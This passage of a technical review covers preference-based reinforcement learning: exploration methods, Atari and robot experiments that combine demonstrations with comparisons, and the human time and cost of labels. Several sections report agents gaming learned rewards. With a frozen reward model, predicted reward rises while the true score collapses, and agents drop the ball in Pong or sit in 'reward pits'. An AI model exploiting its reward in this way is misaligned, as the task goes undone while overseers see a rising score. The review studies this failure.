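Equally good clips needn't look alike, since a robot can cover the same distance by hopping or crawling. But many of the chosen pairs were hard to judge. Mu and colleagues used a scripted teacher that answers at random when the two attempts behind the clips earned nearly the same return. This teacher could tell apart only 24% to 36% of the pairs chosen by disagreement, depending on the task.

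### Producing behaviours that differ

Choosing clips carefully can't help much if all the stored clips are similar. Mu and colleagues argue that PEBBLE's exploration often produces similar clips because it rewards an agent for covering many states, not for doing recognisably different things. An agent might pass through a thousand postures in one long tumble, and any two clips of it would look equally meaningless to the person comparing them.

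Their method, S-EPOA, trains a set of skills before asking any questions. The policy takes an extra input z, which selects a skill, and earns

reward = log q(s | z) − log p(s)

The first term is high when the state s is typical of the skill z, according to a learned model q. The second is high when s is rare overall. For both to be high, each skill has to go to its own part of the environment. S-EPOA then estimates how well each skill does under the current reward model. It shows people clips from skills with different estimates, while still favouring pairs on which the networks disagree.

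For the cheetah, the noisy scripted teacher could tell apart 48% of these pairs, compared with 33% of pairs chosen by disagreement alone. For a two-legged runner, the figures were 46% and 24%. On the four-legged robot's two tasks, the gains were only two to three percentage points. S-EPOA also learned better than PEBBLE and other methods on most tasks when the teacher was noisy.

S-EPOA's advantage may not come from the skills. S-EPOA practised them for 500,000 to a million steps, while PEBBLE explored for only 9,000 in the same experiments. Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA without its skill training, but that version had no exploration phase. PEBBLE with a million steps of exploration would have been a fairer comparison.

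*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) gets varied behaviour by training three agents at once. One agent maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus when a separate network can tell from a state which agent visited it, but only while their predicted return is at least 90% of the first agent's. People then compare clips from different agents. The 90% condition keeps the variety relevant by preventing agents from earning the bonus for strange behaviour that the reward model scores poorly.

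In a small navigation task, four early answers happened to favour the upper left of the map, while the goal was elsewhere. A single agent went there, so all its later clips came from the wrong region, and it was still stuck after 20 answers. With three agents, some clips came from outside the region, and the answers corrected the mistake.

In a test on the two-legged walker, the teacher answered at random whenever two returns were within 10% of each other. PB² reached a return of about 750, against 400 for QPA, which takes its clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and 350 for PEBBLE. With a perfect teacher, PB² and QPA did about equally well, so the variety mainly protects against the teacher's mistakes. It can hurt performance when answers are very scarce. In a maze task, PB² had the lowest average of five methods with eight answers and the highest with 20.

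Driss and colleagues also tried three agents without the bonus, each following its own reward network. They behaved much like a single agent, because the three networks soon learned nearly the same reward. This casts doubt on disagreement as a measure of a reward model's uncertainty, since networks can predict similar rewards for a part of the environment that none of the clips has shown.

### Exploring while the answers come in

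PEBBLE explores without any idea of the task. Once some answers exist, an agent can use them to decide where to explore next. The RUNE method does this with the disagreement among reward networks. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add it to PEBBLE's learned reward:

reward = mean of the networks' predictions + β · their standard deviation

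If the three networks predict 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for a step, and β is 0.05, the bonus is 0.004. If they predict −0.4, 0.3 and 1.0, the mean is the same but the bonus is 0.029. The bonus draws the agent towards behaviour whose reward the answers haven't yet settled, and that behaviour then appears in the next clips. β shrinks during training, so by the end the agent pursues only the learned reward.

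With 2,500 scripted answers, RUNE raised the success rate for unlocking a door from 64% to 80%. But the standard deviation across the five runs was 40 points, which is consistent with four perfect runs and one complete failure. On easier tasks, PEBBLE's success rate was already close to 100%, which left little room for improvement with RUNE.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which RUNE's bonus misdirected exploration. A robot arm had to turn a door lock, but a map of the places it had visited showed that it hadn't gone to the lock especially often. The networks disagreed about many places that had nothing to do with the task.

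SENIOR instead gives the arm a bonus for visiting places that are common in the clips people have preferred but rare in its own experience. The bonus grows with the ratio of the first frequency to the second. After 200,000 steps, the arm was exploring mostly around the lock.

SENIOR also chooses pairs by how the gripper moves. It first keeps the 30% of candidate pairs with the most movement, which removes clips of an arm hanging almost still. From these, it picks pairs in which the gripper moves in a different direction in each clip, so a person can see at once which arm is heading for the door.

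Ni and colleagues added both parts to PEBBLE and trained each agent for a million steps. All three methods in the table began with PEBBLE's exploration phase.

| Task | Scripted answers | PEBBLE | RUNE | PEBBLE with SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 250 | 82% | 54% | 92% |
| Window Close | 250 | 60% | 80% | 98% |
| Handle Press | 250 | 42% | 58% | 94% |
| Window Open | 250 | 20% | 60% | 68% |
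| Door Open | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Door Unlock | 1,000 | 52% | 48% | 84% |

These budgets are small enough for a person to supply, unlike the thousands of answers in the earlier robot-arm experiments. Combined with a stronger base method than PEBBLE, SENIOR averaged 97%. Its policies worked best on a real arm, opening a box in 90% of 20 trials, compared with 30% for PEBBLE. A program gave all the answers, though, so nobody has measured whether people find SENIOR's pairs easier. Both parts of SENIOR rely on the gripper's position, which suits reaching and pushing better than tasks like walking, where the whole body matters.

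*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) needs no separate exploration phase. The agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses these predictions to plan ahead. It scores plans higher for expected reward and for uncertainty about the reward, about what an action will do, and about the value of the situation at the end of the plan. When it chooses clips for comparison, it favours those whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain.

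On ten Meta-World tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over the whole of training, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. A version that planned ahead without any credit for uncertainty averaged 62.6%, so planning alone explains little of the gain. Removing the credit for uncertain rewards, the idea behind RUNE, lowered UBP2's average by less than a percentage point. Removing the credit for actions with uncertain results lowered it to 69.8%, and removing the rule for choosing clips lowered it to 69.3%. At least in these tasks, learning what its actions do seems to help an agent more than seeking out behaviour whose reward is uncertain.

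### Acrobatic flight

Drone loops are a good test of these ideas because few people could demonstrate one, and it is hard to write a reward for a graceful one. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) adopts PEBBLE's exploration phase and combines three ways of choosing pairs. A third of the pairs are random, a third are those on which the reward networks disagree most, and a third match a recent flight with one from before the last update of the reward model. The answers to this last kind put early and later behaviour on one scale.

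They also let the reward model's doubt weaken its predictions. If m₁ and m₂ are the average predicted totals for two flights, and s₁ and s₂ measure how much the networks disagree about each, then

P(1 ≻ 2) = Φ( (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 2 and both disagreements at 1, the model predicts a 92% chance that the person prefers the first flight. If both disagreements are 3, the same gap gives only 68%. The agent also receives a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree, as in RUNE. To stop the networks from becoming too alike, the program resets the worst one before each round of training.

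In simulation, this method reached 88.4% of the performance of an agent trained on a hand-written reward, while Preference PPO reached 55.2%. The policies then flew a real 220-gram drone without further training, performing repeated loops and a vertical figure of eight.

The 88.4% is an imperfect measure of success because the hand-written reward agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time. An agent could score lower and still fly in a way that people prefer. It is also unclear how much the exploration phase contributed. In a separate test on the two-legged walker, Merk and colleagues added the other parts to Preference PPO one at a time. The new preference formula raised the best score from 719 to 778, the random bonus raised it to 829, and the resets lowered it to 815.

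### Exploration or a demonstration?

All these remedies replace a person's skill with the agent's own practice, so nobody has to fly the drone or work out which joint of a four-legged robot to move first. Lee and colleagues avoid demonstrations for this reason, calling them hard to obtain. In a simulator, 10,000 steps of exploration are very easy to run, and even a million may be easier than finding an expert. On a real robot, a million steps of unfamiliar movements could take weeks and cause damage.

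The larger difficulty is that a varied set of states may not include those that matter. If eight numbers describe a robot's state and each has ten clearly different values, there are 100 million combinations, and 10,000 steps can reach at most one in 10,000 of them. A robot learning to walk doesn't need most of them, because falling, crouching and standing already give people something to compare. Learning to use a tool is harder, because nearly all of an arm's possible movements never touch the tool. UBP2's success rate was only 29.9% on a hammering task and 36.4% on a task of sweeping an object into a hole.

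The scripted teachers probably make exploration look more powerful than it is. Meta-World's hidden reward increases with partial progress, such as moving the gripper nearer to a handle, so a scripted teacher can rank two clips even if neither arm touches anything. People can often do this too, but only if they can see which clip shows progress. That can be hard in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where the route to the key may first lead away from it.

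Distance between states is also less informative when the agent sees images. A flashing background changes thousands of pixels without changing the situation, while a key disappearing from the screen changes only a few. The novelty bonus of Burda and colleagues works better with images, but their agents needed a huge amount of play to reach the distant rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. A competent player can show an agent many of those rooms in a few minutes.

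## Demonstrations first, comparisons after

Recordings of a person doing the task can replace an exploration phase, and comparisons can then improve on what the agent has copied. Ibarz and colleagues had Atari agents first clone a person's play and then train on rewards from a model that learned from comparisons, without access to the game's score.

### The training protocol

The preparation has eight steps:

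1. An expert records demonstrations of the game.
2. The program pre-trains the policy on the demonstrations, using 20,000 small batches of recorded steps.
3. The policy plays the game, and the program stores these first trajectories.
4. The program cuts random pairs of clips from them, 500 pairs at the largest budget.
5. The annotator, who may be a person or a synthetic oracle, compares the clips in each pair.
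6. In some experiments, the program adds automatic labels by setting the agent's clips against clips from the demonstrations.
7. The reward model trains on all the labels, using 50,000 batches.
8. The program pre-trains the policy on the demonstrations again, using 60,000 batches.

The main loop then runs for 500 rounds. In each round, the agent plays for 100,000 steps and trains on the reward model's predictions. The program picks new pairs of clips at random, the annotator compares them, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches. The oracle answers at the end of every round, but human annotators answered only about every six hours, or once in 12 rounds.

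The first pre-training gives the annotator something to judge, since the first clips would otherwise show random play. The second is necessary because the learning algorithm, DQfD, needs a reward for every recorded step to compute its value loss. In step 2 the reward model still has random weights and predicts small random rewards, so the value loss is mostly noise. DQfD's large-margin loss needs only the demonstrator's actions, and it is enough to produce a rough copy of the player, which is all that the first comparisons require. By step 8 the reward model has learned from those comparisons, so the agent can learn which recorded situations lead to a high predicted reward. It therefore enters the main loop with values that fit the reward it will be trained on.

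The program recalculates rewards with the current reward model each time it draws a batch, instead of storing them with the agent's experience. This serves the same purpose as PEBBLE's relabelling. Ibarz and colleagues also tried choosing clips by the disagreement among several reward networks, but this was no better than random choice and slowed training, so they used a single network.

### Labels from the demonstrations

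The automatic labels in step 6 take no human time. When the annotator compares k pairs of agent clips, the program matches each of the 2k clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better. The first 500 comparisons therefore add 1,000 automatic labels.

These labels are probably most useful in games with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the oracle rates most pairs of early clips as ties. An automatic label always marks one clip as better, and that clip often shows a room or an object that the agent hasn't reached.

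Ibarz and colleagues note that this method is closely related to GAIL, in which a discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. It has the same weakness, since the automatic labels rank a clip in which the expert stands waiting for an enemy to pass above a clip in which the clone scores. The program limits such errors by making automatic labels only from the first trajectories, when the clone usually plays much worse than the expert.

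### Nine games

The experiment compared four set-ups on nine Atari games: imitation alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both with automatic labels. Each set-up except imitation alone ran with 6,800 requested labels, and again with a half, a quarter and a sixth of that number. Training lasted 50 million steps, and the oracle supplied the requested labels in most runs. Even 6,800 labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

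The table gives rounded average scores with 6,800 labels from the oracle, next to the demonstrator's average.

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons alone | Both, with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
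| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |

Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation. In the abstract they report seven games out of nine, and in the discussion they say that about 1,000 comparisons were enough for this. In the results they report wins in every game except Private Eye, including six games where the win held at every label budget. Six is the most cautious count, because it doesn't depend on choosing a favourable number of labels.

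In Private Eye, imitation alone already worked well, and adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the program also generated labels automatically. The oracle's answers are mostly ties, so the reward model may have too little information to preserve the behaviour the agent copied.

Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and in Hero extra labels didn't help. In Q*bert, about 1,100 labels with demonstrations gave a better result than 6,800 without them. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single recorded game, improved performance significantly, and half of them did about as well as the full set.

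In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance because the margin loss kept pulling the agent back towards the choices of a rather poor player. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually reduced that loss during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still depended on the demonstrations. Automatic labels caused a similar problem in Breakout. The best strategy there is to dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind the wall, but the expert never did this, so the reward model learned from the labels to favour a weaker style of play.

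The demonstrations also have to match what the agent sees. The researchers once masked the score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own images, and in the games that relied most on demonstrations the agent's score dropped to zero. Adding noise to make the agent less sensitive to such differences hurt performance.

### Can comparisons lead the way?

A person could in principle guide exploration with comparisons alone, by preferring clips in which the agent heads somewhere promising. The 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues gave some reason to think this could work, because human judgements helped their agents in Enduro and on the Ant robot.

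The Enduro result now looks less general. Ibarz and colleagues list a score of 0 for the 2017 agent trained with 5,500 labels, apparently from the oracle, while their own agent scored 1,600 with oracle labels and no demonstrations. The human judges had helped the 2017 agent overcome a difficulty that DQN, a different learning algorithm, could overcome without them.

In some of the 2018 runs with demonstrations, contractors supplied the labels. Their labels led to better results than the oracle's only in Beamrider, similar results in most games, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore.

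A learned reward can trap an agent partway to its goal. Suppose the reward model learns to give 0.1 for every step near a ladder, because clips near the ladder looked promising to the annotator. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, staying there forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. If the key is 75 steps away and the steps in between earn nothing, its reward is multiplied by 0.99⁷⁵, or 0.47. Ignoring anything that comes after the key, the agent should leave the ladder only if the key's reward is above about 21. The annotator favoured the ladder as a step towards the key, but the reward model scores the screen, so it gives the reward again at every step the agent stays. This is less of a problem in Enduro, where driving on towards the next car is nearly always right.

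The contractors' other preferences had side effects too. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The contractors also got between 5% and 10% of their labels wrong. When the researchers added errors to the oracle's labels at similar rates, performance fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge but hardly at all in most other games.

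These results don't settle whether people could guide exploration without demonstrations. The runs with comparisons alone used the oracle, which can't favour a step towards the key, and all the human runs included demonstrations. Each game also had only one human run to analyse, so chance may account for some of the differences. Still, the experiment shows that well-meant hints can mislead an agent even when it has a good start. A demonstration avoids this problem because it shows the whole route, including the moment the player leaves the ladder.

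### Freezing the reward model

To test whether a learned reward is sound on its own, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent didn't do significantly better in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward model from the first step, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. This was reward hacking, since the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed.

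The reward model had seemed accurate because in most games its predictions followed the true score well, especially over 1,000 steps. Over 25 steps they followed it less closely, and an agent can exploit the difference. For example, if the model gives its reward slightly before the player touches an object, the agent may do best by repeatedly approaching the object without touching it. The first agent never behaved this way, so no comparison had corrected it.

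When comparisons continue during training, an exploit soon appears in the clips. If the agent spends a tenth of its time on the exploit, about 19% of random pairs include at least one clip of it, and the annotator can rank those clips lower. Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily during ordinary training while the predicted reward rose, particularly when the labels contained errors. They found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

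This protection weakens during training because the program requests fewer labels. On the published schedule, the largest budget provides about 53 new labels per 100,000 steps at the start of the main loop and about 5 at the end. The protection also requires an annotator who recognises the exploit. The oracle always does, because it reads the true score, but a person can be fooled or, as with the dropped balls in Pong, can have taught the unwanted behaviour.

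### Demonstrations as a first guess at the reward

In the Atari protocol, demonstrations mainly shape the policy. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues used them to narrow down the reward itself in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). Their method, DemPref, suits physical robots, for which millions of practice steps and thousands of labels are infeasible.

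DemPref assumes that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot arm's distance from its goal and its height above the table. Only the weights w are unknown. Before any feedback, all weight vectors of length at most 1 are equally likely. A demonstration with feature totals Φ then changes their probabilities according to

P(w | demonstration) ∝ exp(β · w·Φ)

This is the Boltzmann model of a demonstrator, with β again measuring how reliable the person is. The resulting distribution is the prior, a first guess that later evidence corrects. Each comparison multiplies the probability of every w by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer.

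Suppose there are only three candidate rewards and β is 1. One rewards closeness to the goal, one rewards staying low, and one gives each feature a weight of 0.7. The demonstration has feature totals of 2 for closeness and 1 for lowness. The person then compares two new trajectories and prefers the one with a closeness total 1 lower and a lowness total 2 higher.

| Candidate reward | After the demonstration | After the demonstration and the answer | After the answer alone |
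|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness only | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| Both | 45% | 55% | 37% |
| Lowness only | 15% | 24% | 48% |

If the person cared about both features, their answer alone would have suggested the wrong reward. But the demonstration had already made it unlikely that they cared only about keeping low.

Palan and colleagues tested the idea in three simulations, with a program providing both kinds of feedback. After one demonstration and ten questions, DemPref had learned the weights with an accuracy that, without the demonstration, took 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 with a robot arm. On the robot arm, however, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, because good demonstrations were hard to produce and several poor ones made the prior too confident in the wrong weights.

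A variant of the method keeps the demonstration among the options. The person ranks it together with two new trajectories, and the top-ranked one replaces it in the next question. Every question then contains at least one reasonable trajectory, so the person has something worth judging without a pre-trained policy. The change helped most when the original demonstration was poor.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm with seven joints, steering it from a keyboard. The arm had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it twice, once with inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations and once with DemPref from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred DemPref, both for the robot's performance and as the system they would use again.

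Many participants struggled to steer the arm, which put the system with five demonstrations at a disadvantage. In several cases, that system also learned to avoid the block so strongly that when the researchers moved the block closer to the robot, the arm didn't try to reach the goal. But participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to prepare each question, and one participant couldn't tell what a question was meant to find out. The study had no group that used comparisons alone, so it shows the value of adding comparisons to a demonstration, but not the value of adding a demonstration to comparisons.

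### What the theorem about order proves

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, extended DemPref and first changed how it chooses questions. The original rule looks for pairs whose answers are hard to predict, and they prove that a pair of identical trajectories satisfies it perfectly. Their replacement maximises the information gain, which for one question is

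gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first H is the program's uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and the second is the uncertainty that remains if the person's weights w are known. If the two trajectories are identical, the person can only guess, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If half of the likely rewards clearly favour one trajectory and half clearly favour the other, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In tests, people found questions chosen this way significantly easier to answer.

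They then compared two orders of feedback. Their theorem states that asking for demonstrations first yields at least as much information about the reward as asking for them after the comparisons. The argument starts by splitting the total information into two parts:

I(w; demonstrations, answers) = I(w; demonstrations) + I(w; answers | demonstrations)

The first part is the same in either order. The second can be larger if the program has the demonstrations before it chooses its questions, because it can skip questions about what they already show.

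This reasoning is sound for a single question, since the best question given the demonstrations is at least as good as one chosen without them. It has a gap when there are several questions, because the program picks each one greedily, looking only one answer ahead, and a good first question can lead to a poor series. Bıyık and colleagues say that greedy choice has no theoretical guarantee under information gain. The theorem would follow if the program planned the whole series optimally, but they describe that as intractable.

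The theorem also assumes that the person would give the same demonstrations at any time. But someone who has watched the robot's attempts may demonstrate the part it gets wrong, as the expert does in DAgger. The proof also doesn't cover early random behaviour, because DemPref calculates the trajectories for its questions directly instead of taking them from an untrained policy.

In four simulated tasks, Bıyık and colleagues compared giving one demonstration before 15 questions, giving it after them, and giving none. Starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better than ending with it. Leaving it out was much worse, especially when there had been few questions. They used a single demonstration because more would have made the difference between the two orders very small. So for learning a reward, having a demonstration seems to matter much more than when it is given.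 The order matters more for an Atari agent, because its early policy also determines which clips people can compare.

### Letting demonstrations answer every question

*DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) used only automatic preference labels. Its agent learned to chop trees in Minecraft from 25 human demonstrations. Throughout training, the program paired clips of the agent with clips from the demonstrations and always labelled the demonstration as better.

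In its best episode, the DIP-RL agent collected four logs, which was the most the task allowed and the number the person always collected. On average it collected about two and a half times as many as an agent trained on the true reward. But SQIL, a simpler method that gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every agent step a reward of 0, averaged 13.8% more than DIP-RL. Novoseller and colleagues suspect that DIP-RL's changing reward made learning unstable. The labels also stay the same however good the agent becomes, so once it chops trees as well as the person, half of the automatic preferences are in effect wrong, and the method cannot reward it for doing better.

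### A guarantee for the combination

Macuglia and colleagues explain mathematically why demonstrations make comparisons more efficient. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, first clones the expert and uses the same demonstrations to estimate how the environment responds to actions. It then defines a region around the clone, containing only policies whose trajectories have a similar enough distribution to the clone's. The radius of this region shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Finally, BRIDGE collects comparisons only between policies in this region, choosing the pairs whose comparison would reduce its uncertainty most.

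The theorem concerns regret, the total amount by which the policies shown to the person fall short of the best policy. If the best policy scores 10 and the two in one round score 6 and 8, that round adds 3. With high probability, the regret after T rounds satisfies

R_T ≤ Õ( √T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n · γ_min) )

Õ means that the bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. γ_min is the lowest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any pair of situation and action, so rare but necessary actions make the bound worse. Regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and more demonstrations reduce it.

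The bound omits constants, so only ratios between its values are meaningful. With 200 rounds and γ_min = 0.05, the expression in brackets is about 36 for 20 demonstrations and 5.8 for 2,000, so using a hundred times as many demonstrations reduces the bound by a factor of about six.

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on a five-state problem, a four-by-four grid, a two-jointed arm called Reacher, and the four-legged Ant, using 2 to 30 demonstrations. The preferences came from the true reward. BRIDGE had lower total regret than either the clone or comparisons alone in all four environments.

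These tests differ from training an agent that starts at random. In Reacher and Ant, the program made a list of candidate policies by adding small or large amounts of noise to the clone's weights, and used the comparisons to pick the best one rather than to train new ones. The method with comparisons alone searched the unfiltered list, so it benefited from the demonstrations too. BRIDGE's advantage over that method comes from the boundary, so we can learn little from it about the value of having demonstrations at all.

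As in DemPref, the features also have to be known. In Reacher, both methods learned much better with hand-made features that copied the true reward. General-purpose features, such as the average state and action, couldn't represent the penalty for harsh movements, so no number of comparisons would have distinguished two policies that differed only in how harshly they moved.

The theorem's largest assumption is that the demonstrations come from the best possible policy. Under that assumption, BRIDGE's regret bound falls to zero as the number of demonstrations, n, grows, but a clone would also become perfect without any comparisons. Under the conditions of Foster and colleagues, the total shortfall from using the clone for T rounds shrinks like T/n, faster than BRIDGE's bound, which shrinks like T/√n once n is much larger than T. BRIDGE's guarantee is better when demonstrations are few and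 comparisons many.

With an imperfect expert, the boundary excludes far fewer policies. In the grid, 1,000 clean demonstrations left 8% of the candidate policies inside it. When the researchers replaced 20% of the expert's actions with random ones, 95% stayed inside. The theorem assumes that no policy is better than the demonstrator's, so it explains how demonstrations can reduce the number of comparisons needed, but not how comparisons can make an agent better than its demonstrator.

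Ibarz and colleagues claim that their Atari agents beat the demonstrator in Pong and Enduro. The average scores in Breakout were also above the demonstrator's, though they varied widely from run to run. But in all three games, comparisons alone did at least as well as the full combination. In the four games where demonstrations made the biggest difference, the agent scored lower than its demonstrator, by a factor of more than ten in Montezuma's Revenge.

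## How much human feedback is needed

The people who trained a robot arm with DemPref answered 15 questions each, while PEBBLE's oracle answered up to 50,000 for a single task. The number needed depends on the task, the training method and who answers, so a count is hard to interpret without the result it produced.

### The 2017 baseline

The usual reference point is the work of Christiano and colleagues, who collected 700 human comparisons of clips for each of eight simulated robot tasks. A quarter of these comparisons used clips from the untrained policy. On all eight tasks, the resulting agents performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

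"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used 5,500 human answers for each of seven Atari games. In Beamrider and Pong, training on 3,300 answers from a synthetic oracle matched or nearly matched training on the true score. In Seaquest and Q*bert the agent came close to that level but learned more slowly, and in Breakout and Space Invaders it never reached it. In most games, human answers did about as well as the same number of oracle answers or slightly worse.

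The researchers also taught three behaviours that have no programmed reward, answering the questions themselves. Teaching the Hopper robot to backflip took 900 answers, and teaching the Half-Cheetah robot to move forward on one leg took 800, each in under an hour. Teaching an agent to keep level with the other cars in Enduro took about 1,300 answers.

Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and the experiments with contractors needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The number of answers can be a poor guide to effort. Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to rank whole trajectories, which takes longer per answer. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but used less than ten times as much human time.

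On the robot tasks, 700 human answers were about as effective as 350 to 700 oracle answers, except with the Ant robot, where human answers worked better than the oracle's. In Atari, human answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer oracle answers. These ratios are rough because each compares a single human run with an average of three or five oracle runs, and because one of the researchers gave the answers on two of the robot tasks.

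### Feedback and results, 2017 to 2026

In most later studies, a program answered the questions. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tests from much the same team as PEBBLE, used simulated teachers with human-like faults. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) used a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text.

| Study | Who answered | Feedback per task | Result | Target |
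|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017, simulated robots | People | 700 comparisons | Close to training on the true reward | Full performance |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017, Atari | People | 5,500 comparisons | Mixed | Full performance |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017, backflip | The researchers | 900 comparisons | Repeated flips, landing upright | New behaviour, judged by eye |
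| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018, Atari | Mostly an oracle | 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons, plus 12 to 84 minutes of demonstrations | With 6,800, below training on the true score in 7 of 9 games | Full performance |
| PEBBLE, 2021, simulated robots | Oracle | 1,400 comparisons | Matched training on the true reward | Full performance |
| PEBBLE, 2021, backflip | The researchers | 50 comparisons | A backflip | New behaviour, judged by eye |
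| Lee and colleagues, 2021, walking | Simulated teachers | 500 to 2,000 comparisons | Good with correct answers, often poor with wrong ones | Full performance |
| Lee and colleagues, 2021, robot arm | Simulated teachers | 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons | The same pattern | Full performance |
| SENIOR, 2025, robot arm | Oracle | 250 or 1,000 comparisons | 68% to 98% success | Full performance |
| Torne and colleagues, 2026, toast task | People | Over 1,477 answers about 295 pairs | Best of the methods tested, averaged over four tasks | Full performance |
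| Katkuri and colleagues, 2026, robot arm | Vision-language model | 728 rankings of three to five images | 22% to 86% success | Full performance |

Almost every row concerns the score or success rate at the end of training. None of the counts measures how many answers an agent needed before it first behaved sensibly. The backflips come closest, since the researchers stopped when the robot did what they wanted, but a reliable backflip is well beyond the first sensible movement.

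The label schedules allow a rough estimate of how many labels an agent needs to stop playing at random. On the largest 2018 budget, about 2,300 of the 6,800 labels had arrived by the end of the first tenth of training. An agent that stopped playing at random within that time had used at most about a third of its labels. This assumes that labels alone are enough, which they weren't in games such as Montezuma's Revenge.

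### Hours and wages

At three to five seconds each, 6,800 labels take 5.7 to 9.4 hours. At the rate Ibarz and colleagues give, 750 labels an hour or 4.8 seconds each, they take 9.1 hours.

The four Beamrider demonstrations contain 38,665 recorded steps, or about 43 minutes of play at 15 steps a second, the rate Ibarz and colleagues use when they add up demonstration time. The demonstrations for all nine games total about 5.6 hours, less than the labelling time for one game on the full budget. This total excludes the time the game tester had already spent getting good at the games.

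Annotators also have to be available at the right times. The 2018 runs with human annotators had room for about 42 labelling sessions, one every six hours, so nine hours of work were spread over about ten days. After the first 500 labels, an average session needed about 150 labels, which took about 12 minutes.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36, or five hours' pay at the US minimum wage. A day of computing for the same run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion assumes contractors earn the minimum wage. If the judgements needed someone paid five times as much, the labels would cost about $180, far more than the computing. The estimate also leaves out the work of hiring people, instructing them and checking their answers.

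### Bits per answer and bits per action

The one-bit ceiling on a plain choice between two clips rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if a tie counts as a third answer. Mistakes lower it. If a person presses the wrong key with probability e, a plain choice carries at most

1 + e · log₂ e + (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

bits. At the 2018 annotators' error rates of 5% to 10%, that leaves 0.71 to 0.53 bits per label. At 750 labels an hour this makes roughly 400 to 540 bits, in line with the estimate by Ibarz and colleagues of a few hundred bits an hour.

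A demonstrated action is a choice among 18 joystick positions, so it carries at most log₂ 18 ≈ 4.17 bits. At 15 actions a second, an hour of play carries at most about 225,000 bits, 300 times the maximum for an hour of labelling. The Beamrider demonstrations carry at most about 161,000 bits, compared with at most 6,800 for the full set of labels.

The true figure for demonstrations is far lower because successive actions are highly correlated. A player who holds the joystick to the left for a second produces 15 recorded actions from one decision. Suppose a player repeats the previous action 95% of the time and otherwise switches to one of the other 17 at random. Each action then carries about 0.49 bits, and the Beamrider recordings carry about 19,000 bits in total. Many of those bits are also irrelevant to the task. Whether the player turned at step 100 or step 101 may depend only on reaction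 time. In Pong, the paddle only moves up and down, so most of the 18 joystick positions duplicate one another.

The experiments suggest an exchange rate far below 300 to 1. Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The saving was larger in Q*bert, where an agent trained with 2.9 hours of human time (84 minutes of demonstrations and about 90 minutes of labelling, for the smallest set of labels) did better than one trained with 9.1 hours of labelling alone. Across the nine games, the worst rescaled score with demonstrations, 3,400 labels and automatic labels was better than the median score with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

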